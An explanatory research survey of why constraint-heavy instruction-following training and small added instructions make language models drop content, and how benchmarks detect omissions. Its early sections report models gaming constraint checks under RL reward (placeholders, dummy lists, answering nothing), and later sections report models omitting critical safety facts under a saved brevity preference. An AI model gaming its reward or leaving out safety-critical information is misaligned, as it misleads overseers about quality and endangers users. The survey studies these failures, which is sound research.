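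- With only program-based checks, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%.
- Without IntentCheck, the IFEval score reached 90.0%, higher than the 83.73% of the full system, but the hack rate was high.
- Adding a KL penalty did not bring the hack rate down when IntentCheck was absent.
- A 7B judge still reduced hacking substantially, and a 32B judge did slightly better.

The second result is the most telling, because anyone choosing between the two models by IFEval score would pick the one that cheats more.

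The trap prompts detect only tricks that Guo and colleagues anticipated, mainly copied placeholders, dummy lists and repetition. A bare "config" would not match any of these, so the hack rate may miss many ordinary omissions. IntentCheck also may not always protect content. On FollowBench, a separate benchmark, the 7B model met 57.6% of the content requirements before training and 48.8% after. The 32B model improved slightly, from 69.6% to 71.2%. The content part of FollowBench is small, so neither change is strong evidence.

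How the two checks are combined affects the reward for a response that passes only one of them. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check constraints on style and content, then averages the two verdicts to get the final reward. A response that passes all the program checks but ignores the content requirements therefore gets 0.5, while under IntentCheck's rule it would get zero. The reasoning model also checks only written constraints, so it could miss an unanswered request if none of them covered the answer.

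Even so, the judge made a large difference. Peng and colleagues trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 twice, once with the full method and once with program checks alone. The full method raised its score on CFBench, whose checklists include content, from 63 to 72. Program checks alone lowered that score to 59, although they raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 74.7. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the judge's value, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, and training without the judge left all of them unchecked.

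On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the same model's score from 7.9 to 22.0 but lowered a second model's from 16.6 to 15.5. Adding a judge therefore doesn't guarantee better answers to ordinary requests, though it avoided the large drop that Pyatkin and colleagues saw.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried a different kind of judge, a reward model trained to predict human preferences. If a response passes at least one constraint, it gains 1 point when the reward model rates it highly and loses 0.5 when it doesn't. With this change, Tülu 3 8B scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5, but its IFBench score rose only from 25.5 to 30, versus 44.6 with the constraint reward alone. The trade-off is similar to CALIF's.

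Judges are also slow. Peng and colleagues ran theirs on eight GPUs, and waiting for its judgments took about 80% of each training step. CALIF needs no judge during training and at most one extra pass of the frozen model over each response. When Yoon and colleagues compared it with rewards from two LLM judges, CALIF did better than both on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Training with the judges generally produced higher-quality responses, but the judges had an advantage on quality because the training reward and the evaluation used the same grading prompt.

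### Are the quality scores fair?

That grading prompt has the judge consider creativity and depth, including whether the response covers the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". A concise answer that supplies everything the user needs could lose points on both. LLM judges may also favour long responses for other reasons. Some of the fall from 4.51 to 2.96 may therefore reflect answers that were shorter but still complete.

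A preference for length can't explain the whole drop in score, because the model with the direct likelihood bonus wrote by far the longest responses in the table and received the lowest score. Other graders also found losses when they checked specific requirements instead of giving an overall score. Yoon and colleagues tested all five settings on three such benchmarks, with nine measures in total. IF-RLVR improved on the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. On a measure of how useful and factual the answers were, IF-RLVR lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 51.1 to 40.9. There is therefore good evidence of a drop, but its size on the 10-point scale is less certain.

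Some constraints conflict with the request. One IFBench constraint reads, "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with one word changed and not answer it. A model that obeys follows the prompt, but a judge given only the original request will score it very low. The training constraints include similar ones, so to some extent IF-RLVR explicitly teaches models not to answer. Pyatkin and colleagues say they checked the benchmark by hand for cases where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but these constraints are still on their published list.

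Two of the 58 constraints, or about 3.4%, rule out a good answer. If the prompts are spread evenly over the constraints, and each response under these two fell by the maximum of nine points, they would lower the average by about 0.3. The average fell by 1.55. Many other constraints, such as the one that dictates the first letter of every word, make a good answer harder but still possible, and a fair judge would make some allowance for those.

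Quality fell by 1.26 points even among responses that passed the instruction checks both before and after training. Conflicts between a constraint and the request can't easily explain this drop, because a response that obeyed such a constraint before training would already have scored low and had little room to fall. Such conflicts can explain part of the larger decline among responses that had failed the checks before training.

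### Do larger models do the same?

Yoon and colleagues ran their controlled training experiments on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Guo and colleagues trained a 32B model, but they used a 7B model to test what happens without IntentCheck. These experiments don't establish how larger models would behave. Larger models might be able to answer the request and meet the constraints at the same time, and would then gain less from sacrificing the answer, or they might find more ways to exploit the check.

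The evidence from larger models is mostly correlational. Yoon and colleagues note that models whose developers report using RL for instruction following, including DeepSeek V4, tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low response quality. But these models differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies can retrain one without that stage to see what changes. Pyatkin and colleagues compared four models of similar size and found that the tendency to favour constraints over the request was strongest in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and weakest in a 70B version of Tülu 3.

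Results from Goldstein and colleagues suggest that large models don't always neglect content when a prompt has many constraints. Their benchmark prompts set a document's outline and specify each section's content and formatting. Most of the score depends on content. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to Yoon's prompt, averaged 0.94 out of 1 on these documents, and content was among the requirements that every leading model met almost perfectly. The LLM judge that graded content agreed only moderately well with human graders, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, DeepSeek V4 Pro can evidently produce a lot of content under constraints when the prompt specifies that content. Yoon's prompt specified the five numbers but left the model to infer how full the explanation should be. The model's training may have taught it to neglect the explanation, but small constraints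 can also shorten answers without any such training, so the cause can't be determined from one terse reply.

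## Why do small added instructions make answers lose content?

An added instruction can make an answer shorter and less complete even when the instruction has nothing to do with length or content. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added the sentence "Do not use any commas in your response" to ordinary questions. The average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shrank from 685 tokens to 297. They call this effect constraint-induced response collapse.

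### Eight small bans

The test used 40 prompts, ten each asking for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. One was "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." To each prompt the researchers added one of eight instructions, which banned:

- commas
- colons
- semicolons
- lists
- the word "the"
- five linking words, such as "however"
- commas and colons
- commas and lists

GPT-4o scored the constrained and unconstrained answers from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. It read them side by side, because grading each answer alone showed a much smaller loss. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell 25.9%, from 8.89 without the bans to 6.59 with them.

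| Instruction-tuned model | Change in comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unconstrained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

Larger size did not prevent the loss, since the 70B Llama model lost more content than the 8B one. None of the seven models is among the newest, so current assistants may lose less.

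At least part of the loss seems to come from the presence of the instruction, rather than the difficulty of writing without a common character. Few explanations need a semicolon, but banning semicolons still led to losses of 25.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the colon ban only 65.8% of the time, yet the unconstrained answer won all 40 comparisons.

Nobody asks for an explanation without commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried four instructions that a company might really use:

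| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No preamble, such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedge instead of stating facts directly | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The plain-language instruction asks for simpler content, so some of that loss is intended. The strangest result came with the "no preamble" instruction, where Qwen-2.5-7B's answers fell from 448 words to 113 although the instruction concerned only how they began.

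Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the opening phrase triggers a long, structured answer. In a related test, the model's next-token probabilities with and without a ban already differed substantially in the first three tokens. Llama-3.1-8B normally opened with a bold heading, but with a ban it began with a plain sentence. However, the "no preamble" instruction also told the model to start directly with the first substantive sentence. Many people would take that as a hint to be brief, and the model may have learned to do the same.

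### How much of the lost content mattered?

A less comprehensive answer may still be complete. The judge's instructions rewarded examples, edge cases and structured explanation, whether or not the user wanted them. Someone who asks for an explanation of gradient descent "in simple terms" might be happy with the shorter answer.

To check whether the models had cut only padding, the researchers had GPT-4o list 11 to 20 factual claims from each unconstrained answer and look for them in the constrained ones. They did this for eight prompts and three models. On average, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length. If the models had cut only padding, they should have kept a much larger share of the claims than of the length.

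The 49.8% figure probably overstates the loss, because the study has no control in which a model answers the same prompt twice without a ban. Two such answers would also contain different claims. Under the list ban, Mistral-7B's answers were slightly longer than before, at 105.5% of the original length, and the judge rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive, but they contained only 59.2% of the original claims. Mistral-7B had evidently replaced many claims with new ones, which the count doesn't include.

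Llama-3.1-8B's results support the same conclusion. It kept between 54.6% and 62.0% of the claims under every ban, although its answers ranged from 49.2% to 92.5% of the unconstrained length. If a second unconstrained answer would share about 60% of its claims with the first, the bans lowered the overall share of claims kept to 50% from a baseline of 60%, not 100%.

The human ratings are better evidence that the answers got worse. Ten evaluators with graduate-level education in science or engineering rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer came from a constrained prompt. They rated the constrained answers 17.1% less helpful for Mistral-7B, 27.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Ratings for comprehensiveness fell by similar amounts.

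Ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of conciseness and readability, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reject the explanation that evaluators simply preferred longer answers. Their averages leave out correctness, which they had listed as one of the four information criteria and which fell less than the other three. With correctness included, ratings of information still fell 1.3 to 2.0 times as much.

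### Does instruction tuning cause it?

The researchers gave the same prompts and bans to the base versions of three models. Under the bans, answers from the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B became 7% more comprehensive, while those from its instruction-tuned version became 48% less comprehensive. For Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness fell by 8% in the base version and 26% in the tuned version. For Mistral-7B, it fell by 11% and 17%.

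The proposed explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of forms for a good answer, such as a heading followed by numbered steps. When a ban blocks the usual form, the model falls back on a short paragraph because it has no other way to organize a full answer. This fits the evidence from response tuning that models learn much of the form of an answer separately from its content. It also fits one exception on a second set of prompts, where Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on maths questions because its answers to them were already short and formulaic. But Qwen-2.5-7B lost 51% on the same questions, so the exception doesn't hold for every model.

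The base models are an imperfect comparison because they scored only about 6 out of 10 without any ban, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. A base model may also ignore the ban, treating it as more text to continue. The published compliance rates can't rule this out because they cover only two of the tuned models. Instruction tuning clearly made the effect much larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, but the evidence for Mistral-7B is weak.

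### Writing first and rewriting afterwards

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the collapse as a planning failure. On this view, the model could write a full answer without commas, but it plans a short one when the question comes with a ban on commas.

The test used ten prompts and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". In the two-pass version, the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to follow the ban. This table shows the length of the constrained answers as a share of the unconstrained length.

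| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B explained how vaccines work in seven steps and 402 words. When told not to use "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. A rewrite of the first answer without "the" kept all seven steps and was 323 words long.

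The experiment shows that the models could produce long answers that obey the bans, though Qwen-2.5-7B recovered only 40% of its length when commas were banned. It is weaker evidence about why they don't do so in one pass, because only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive. A fairer comparison would include that instruction in both prompts. The experiment also measured length, not which claims survived.

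A second test used perplexity to check whether full answers that obey the bans are unlikely text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is to a model on average. For the base models, the rewritten answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.51 times with Mistral-7B, so such text is not very unusual. The ratio for Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.54, which may explain its partial recovery.

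Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues add that Qwen-2.5-7B was not just choosing the likelier text, because its short answers had a higher perplexity than its rewritten ones (5.6 against 5.1). But perplexity is averaged per token, and the short answer as a whole is much more likely than the rewritten one. At those perplexities, a 75-token short answer has a total log-probability of about −129, and a 430-token rewritten answer has one of about −701.

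### Can a probe see the short answer coming?

The other evidence for a planning failure comes from the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token of the prompt. Researchers fit a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the length of the answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any of it.

The standard measure of fit is:

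R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean length)

Across five instruction-tuned models, the best probes scored from 0.51 for Mistral-7B to 0.94 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean. Scores were generally higher for models that lost more content, with a correlation of 0.92. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that a short answer is already determined by the time the model has processed the prompt.

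The prompts were 40 questions, each in three versions: no ban, a ban on commas and a ban on "the". Each probe was fitted to constrained and unconstrained prompts together, so it could score well just by detecting whether the prompt contains a ban.

Suppose unconstrained answers average L tokens and constrained ones average rL, and lengths vary around both averages with a standard deviation of s. One third of the prompts have no ban. A probe that detects only the ban, and predicts the average for that group, has:

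R² = B / (B + s²), where B = (1/3)(2/3)(L − rL)²

Here B is the variance due to the difference between the two averages. If s is 20% of L, the fit depends on the size of the collapse as follows.

| Length of constrained answers (r) | R² from detecting the ban alone |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 13% | 0.81 |

This probe uses no information about the individual question, yet its fit improves as the collapse gets larger. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore what we would expect if a probe detected only whether a prompt was constrained. The researchers had noticed a version of this problem and chose to predict length because telling constrained prompts from unconstrained ones would be trivial, but pooling the two kinds of prompt brings the problem back.

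Results from different layers strengthen the suspicion that the strong fit comes from detecting an extra sentence rather than from a plan for the answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, R² was already 0.766 in the first layer tested, where the model has done very little processing. Studies without this pooling found little signal that early. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers predicted length poorly and middle layers predicted it best. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, reports almost no signal in shallow layers and a sharp rise around layer 10.

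The probes on base models had a negative R², as low as −4.04, so they did worse than guessing the mean. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take this to suggest that instruction tuning creates the plan. But they fitted these probes to 30 examples instead of 120, and with thousands of inputs and so few examples, a probe can easily fit noise. Dong and colleagues found that the hidden states of base models did predict length, though less well than those of tuned models. Base models also changed their answers little under the bans, so detecting a ban would not have helped the probe.

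Models seem to carry some information about length before they start to write. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted probes to ordinary prompts with no added bans. On school maths problems, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe cut this to 42.3. A formula that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary cut it to 50.5, half the probe's improvement, so some of what the probe detects is in the wording of the question.

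Merzouk and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly while the model wrote. Pushing the states either way along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to 155 or 283. The team did not test random directions for comparison, and they avoid the word "plan" because a model may contain information about length without using it. Fitting separate probes to constrained and unconstrained prompts would be a better test of the planning explanation. For now, the two-pass experiment is stronger evidence, though it shows more clearly what the models can write than how they choose what to write.

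### Instructions the model had already followed

Another possibility is that the added instruction draws a model's attention away from the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this with constraints that should not make the task harder. They collected tasks that a model had solved and extracted five features from each successful answer, such as its word count, a keyword and the method it used. They then gave the model each task again with those features as requirements.

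The models often failed, even though their own earlier answers would have passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 tested, still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the coding tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. In some failures, the model found the right core solution but left out a unit or a special case that the code had to handle.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone could explain the drop by rewording maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Across six models, scores fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points with rewording and 10.6 with constraints. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half the loss with constraints, so the constraints themselves account for at most the other half.

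Seven models gave more attention to the constraint's words in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. This is consistent with distraction, but the extra attention could also result from the answer going wrong. The study's tasks have answers that a program or a key can check, so the results also don't measure how much explanation a constraint removes from an open-ended answer.

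### A saved preference for short answers

To know whether lost content mattered, researchers must decide what the user needs before reading the answers. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) did this for 100 everyday decisions about topics such as health, money and safety. For each scenario, Cahyono listed two or three critical items, facts that protect the user or could change the decision.

Many assistants save notes about a user and apply them to later conversations. Cahyono tested the effect of one such note, "Prefers short, simple answers", by adding it while keeping the question and the user's circumstances the same. Two LLM judges graded each answer, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

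| Model | Missing a critical item, no saved preference | With the preference | With the preference, and no sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% |

The judges often disagreed about whether an answer signalled a gap, so the figures in the last column are less certain than the others.

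When a user says they like short answers, a model that leaves out some content is following the request. But a person who once asked for a short answer about a recipe probably didn't mean to give up safety warnings about a generator. The models did make some distinction between critical and optional content. When its memory contained a preference or a trait such as anxiety, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 70% of critical items, down from 88%, and 23% of optional items, down from 45%.

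Most of the loss came from answers being shorter. The saved preference cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer from 482 words to 38. Across all five models, answers written with notes like this in memory missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without them. Compared with answers of the same length, they missed one only 3 points more often.

A short answer can still include what matters. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage has lost power and asks where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. Without the saved preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words, beginning with a warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage. With the preference, it used 23 words to suggest a covered porch or overhang, at least 20 feet from the house, the garage and any windows or doors.

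The 23-word answer kept the warning about distance but omitted the reason for it, carbon monoxide. The two judges disagreed on whether the answer warned against indoor use, so it passed under Cahyono's rule. "Never run it indoors; the fumes can kill" would have added eight words.

Some models write down a decision to leave things out in their reasoning before they answer. When the saved notes described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, 78% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning texts contained a decision to omit information for that reason, compared with 1% without the notes. In one case, where the user was about to buy a house near a river, the reasoning included the instruction "Avoid numbers, just types", and the answer left out that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days. Such reasoning is more direct evidence of a decision than a probe can give, but GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash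 wrote hardly any of it and still omitted critical items.

An assistant can also save a preference from outside text that it reads, with similar effects on later answers.

### Deciding what to say before shortening it

Cahyono tested two remedies with prompts that encouraged short, simple answers more strongly than the saved line alone. The memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also wrote "Please keep it simple".

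The first remedy was an instruction to keep anything that could affect the user's decision, safety, money or legal position, and to say in one line if details were missing. The second was to answer in two stages. The model first saw the question and the user's circumstances, but not the notes about anxiety or brevity, and listed one to three points the user had to know. It then saw everything and wrote a short answer that had to include those points.

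| Model | Missing a critical item under pressure | With the one-line instruction | With the two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The two-stage answer did clearly better than the instruction for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5. Like writing freely and rewriting afterwards, it has the model choose the content before it receives the instruction about style. It should also use fewer tokens than rewriting, because its first stage produces a short list instead of a full answer. But it can only protect points that the model lists, and no model returned to the rate it had without the pressure.

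Both remedies cut gaps without any warning to 8% of answers or fewer, but the second stage told the model to add a line saying that more details were available. That general line counts as a warning even though it doesn't tell a generator owner that the missing detail is a lethal gas.

The study can't show how often people would be harmed. AI models wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in the 25 subject areas, approved them. In another test, GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer. About 22% of its plans were harmful or uninformed with the saved preference and 20% without it, too small a difference to rule out chance. But GPT-6 Luna presumably already has information about carbon monoxide that some human readers will lack.

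### Brevity instructions in products

Brevity can also improve an answer. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, studied 115 benchmark problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Telling the large models to answer briefly, in under 50 words for maths, raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Hakim argues that writing longer answers had led the models to make mistakes. The gain is probably inflated, because Hakim selected problems where the large models had done badly with the usual prompt, and almost any change of prompt might have helped. Each problem also has one short correct answer, so a response could leave out the explanation and still be marked correct.

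Results for open-ended answers depend heavily on whether people or an automatic judge check them. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) introduces a way to shorten a model's responses without retraining it. An automatic judge marked 22.9% of the shortened responses as missing requested information, compared with 12.6% of the originals. But people who read 24 of the shortened responses considered none of them incomplete, and the judge's ratings agreed only weakly with human ratings overall.

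The problem has been confirmed in at least one widely used product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, including a length limit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. The prompt allowed up to 25 words between actions and added: "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

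Anthropic introduced the limit on 16 April because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, and removed it on 20 April. Anthropic says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The complaints had two other causes, a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Both began before the limit, so the limit can't explain the earliest complaints. The published score measures coding ability and doesn't show how many answers left something out.

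The exception for tasks that need more detail did not prevent the damage. A model has to judge when the exception applies, and a coding agent may need to write between actions to keep track of its work.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had recently cut the prompt by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work.

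## How do graders detect that part of a request was left out?

To detect an omission, a grader has to compare the response with some idea of a full answer. The grader can infer from the request what a full answer should include, follow a checklist that an expert wrote beforehand, or use a list of facts collected from documents. The choice affects which omissions the grader finds, since a grader using a list is unlikely to look for facts that aren't on it.

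### The eligibility filter in FACTS Grounding

The filter that disqualifies replies like the one about wind energy starts from the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the LLM judge no list of expected content, so the judge has to write its own. Their prompt sets out these steps:

1. List the instructions in the user's request, and highlight anything unusual that the user specifically asked for.
2. Work out what type of task it is, and add the instructions that such a task implies.
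3. Rank the instructions by importance.
4. Decide whether the test response meets, partly meets or doesn't meet each instruction. Do the same for a baseline response, a second answer to the same request that helps the judge calibrate.
5. Consider whether the reasoning might be wrong, then give a verdict of no issues, minor issues or major issues.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main causes of the Great Depression as explained in a historical article. The reply says only that it was "a difficult time in history with many causes and effects." A judge following the steps would list two stated instructions, to name causes and to pick out the main ones, and probably an implied one, to give specifics from the article. The reply meets none of them. If the baseline response named bank failures and stock market speculation, the omissions would be even more obvious.

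Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) grade each response separately, and a response is ineligible only if all three find major issues. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every claim in it. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule because they wanted to measure faithfulness to the document and remove only the worst responses.

All three judges had a higher macro F1 when the prompt left out the source document, so the final version includes only the request and the two responses. Without the document, a judge can detect that a reply names no causes of the Great Depression, but if the reply names two of the article's five main causes, the judge may miss the omission unless the baseline response mentions the others.

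### What the filter did to the scores

Jacovi and colleagues published scores for nine models before and after disqualification. These are five of them, as the average percentage of responses that counted as accurate:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
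| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

The averages of all nine models fell, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 1% to 5%, which doesn't match these averages. The top two models swapped places, but the gap between them was less than a point both times, well within the margin of error of almost two points.

If some of the responses that the filter disqualified had already failed on accuracy, the model's score drops by less than the share disqualified. For example, a vague reply with one unsupported claim scores zero with or without the filter. This overlap matters most for a model like o1-preview, which had already failed on accuracy in 38% of its responses.

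### How many evasive answers stayed in

The small drop might suggest that models rarely dodged the request. But the filter's own validation suggests that it missed most of the responses it was looking for. Jacovi and colleagues tested each judge on 450 responses with known labels:

| Judge | Positives missed | Negatives wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% | 68.2% |
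| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% | 69.6% |

These percentages exactly fit a set of 150 positives and 300 negatives, but the paper doesn't specify whether "positive" means eligible or ineligible. The numbers suggest it means ineligible, although the paper describes the task as detecting eligible responses.

The 150 positives were more likely the ineligible responses than the eligible ones. If they were the eligible ones, the judges rejected 94, 111 and 121 of them, or 326 rejections in total. The total could be at most 300 if no response was rejected by all three judges, so all three must have rejected at least 26 of the same responses. The filter would then have thrown out at least 17% of eligible responses, and the leaderboard scores should have fallen by much more than 2.9 points. This inference assumes that the responses in the test were broadly similar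 to those on the leaderboard.

On this reading, each judge alone missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible responses. The filter disqualifies a response only if all three judges do, so it must miss at least as many as GPT-4o, which caught 29 of the 150. At least four in five ineligible responses would therefore stay in, while at most 5% of eligible responses would be wrongly disqualified. The accuracy figures obscure how many ineligible responses were missed, because a judge that passed every response would have scored 66.7%.

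The filter may work better on replies as empty as the one about the Great Depression, but the published rates don't separate these from subtler cases. The filter is reasonable protection against a model getting a high leaderboard score with one vague sentence per prompt, but it is a poor way to estimate how often models leave out part of a request.

In the second version of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested how well the new judges spot unsupported claims in 320 responses, but reported no new test of the eligibility filter. The newer models may well be better at filtering, and if the judges must still be unanimous, two will agree more often than three would. However, the paper gives only final scores for this part of the benchmark, so the effect of the new filter is unknown.

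### Checklists written in advance

Because each FACTS judge writes its own list of instructions, two judges can grade the same response against different requirements. A fixed checklist avoids this. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them.

One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Graders check the response against eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no."

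Three of the eight questions concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A response that stopped after the tenth review would fail all three and score 5/8, although it left out only the summary. The penalty for an omission therefore depends partly on how many questions the expert wrote about the missing part.

Qin and colleagues compared the checklist with an overall rating from 1 to 5. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions both ways. The researchers then measured how well the experts agreed on which of two models had done better, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for the overall rating and 0.53 for the checklist. An overall rating leaves each expert to decide how much a missing detail matters, which may be why they agreed less. But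 the experts always gave the overall rating first, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the responses better the second time.

The yes/no questions also made it practical to replace the experts with crowd workers or GPT-4. Grading those 250 responses took the experts 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $1,416. Crowd workers cost $187.50, and GPT-4 cost $19.40 and took an hour. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer on 89% of the questions, and the crowd workers on 84%.

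An error rate of 11% per question has a larger effect on comparisons between responses. GPT-4's answers were used to decide which of two responses to the same instruction was better, or whether they were tied. The result matched the experts' for only 59% of pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie, and GPT-4 reversed the experts' order in just 3% of cases.

### One response, three scores

An evaluator has to turn a checklist's yes/no answers into a score. Suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine and wants to know the deadline, where to send the appeal, what evidence to include and what happens if the appeal fails, all in under 100 words. Response A covers the evidence and what happens if the appeal fails, and it stays within the limit. Response B covers the deadline, the address and the evidence, but runs to 130 words. Counting the word limit, each response meets three of the five requirements.

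The mean score is the share of requirements met. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For the weighted score, suppose the evaluator gives the deadline and the address a weight of 3 each and the other three requirements a weight of 1 each, for a total of 9.

| Response | Mean | All-or-nothing | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evidence, outcome, word limit | 0.6 | 0 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
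| B: deadline, address, evidence | 0.6 | 0 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

Only the weighted score reflects that the user can send an appeal with the help of response B but not response A, but somebody has to choose the weights. *TOWER* (2024) tests ways to have GPT-4 Turbo choose them for InFoBench's questions, including ranking the questions, scoring them directly and arranging them in a tree.

InFoBench divides the number of requirements met across all prompts by the total number of requirements, so a prompt with more requirements counts for more. If a model met three of five requirements on one prompt and all ten on another, its InFoBench score would be 13/15, or 0.87. The average of the two prompts' separate scores would be 0.80, and the all-or-nothing score, which counts only prompts with every requirement met, would be 0.50.

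*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the all-or-nothing score on a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote the prompts and a checklist of up to 20 items for each, and the researchers kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the responses. GPT-5 scored highest at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. Developers have released stronger models since.

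A response can fail the all-or-nothing rule without leaving out any information, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 left something out of 22% of its responses. In one grading example from the paper, a user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with each trail name in bold, italics and underlining. The response lists eight hikes in the right order, with descriptions and times, but the names are only in bold. It omits no information about the hikes and meets six of seven requirements, for a mean score of 0.86, but it scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

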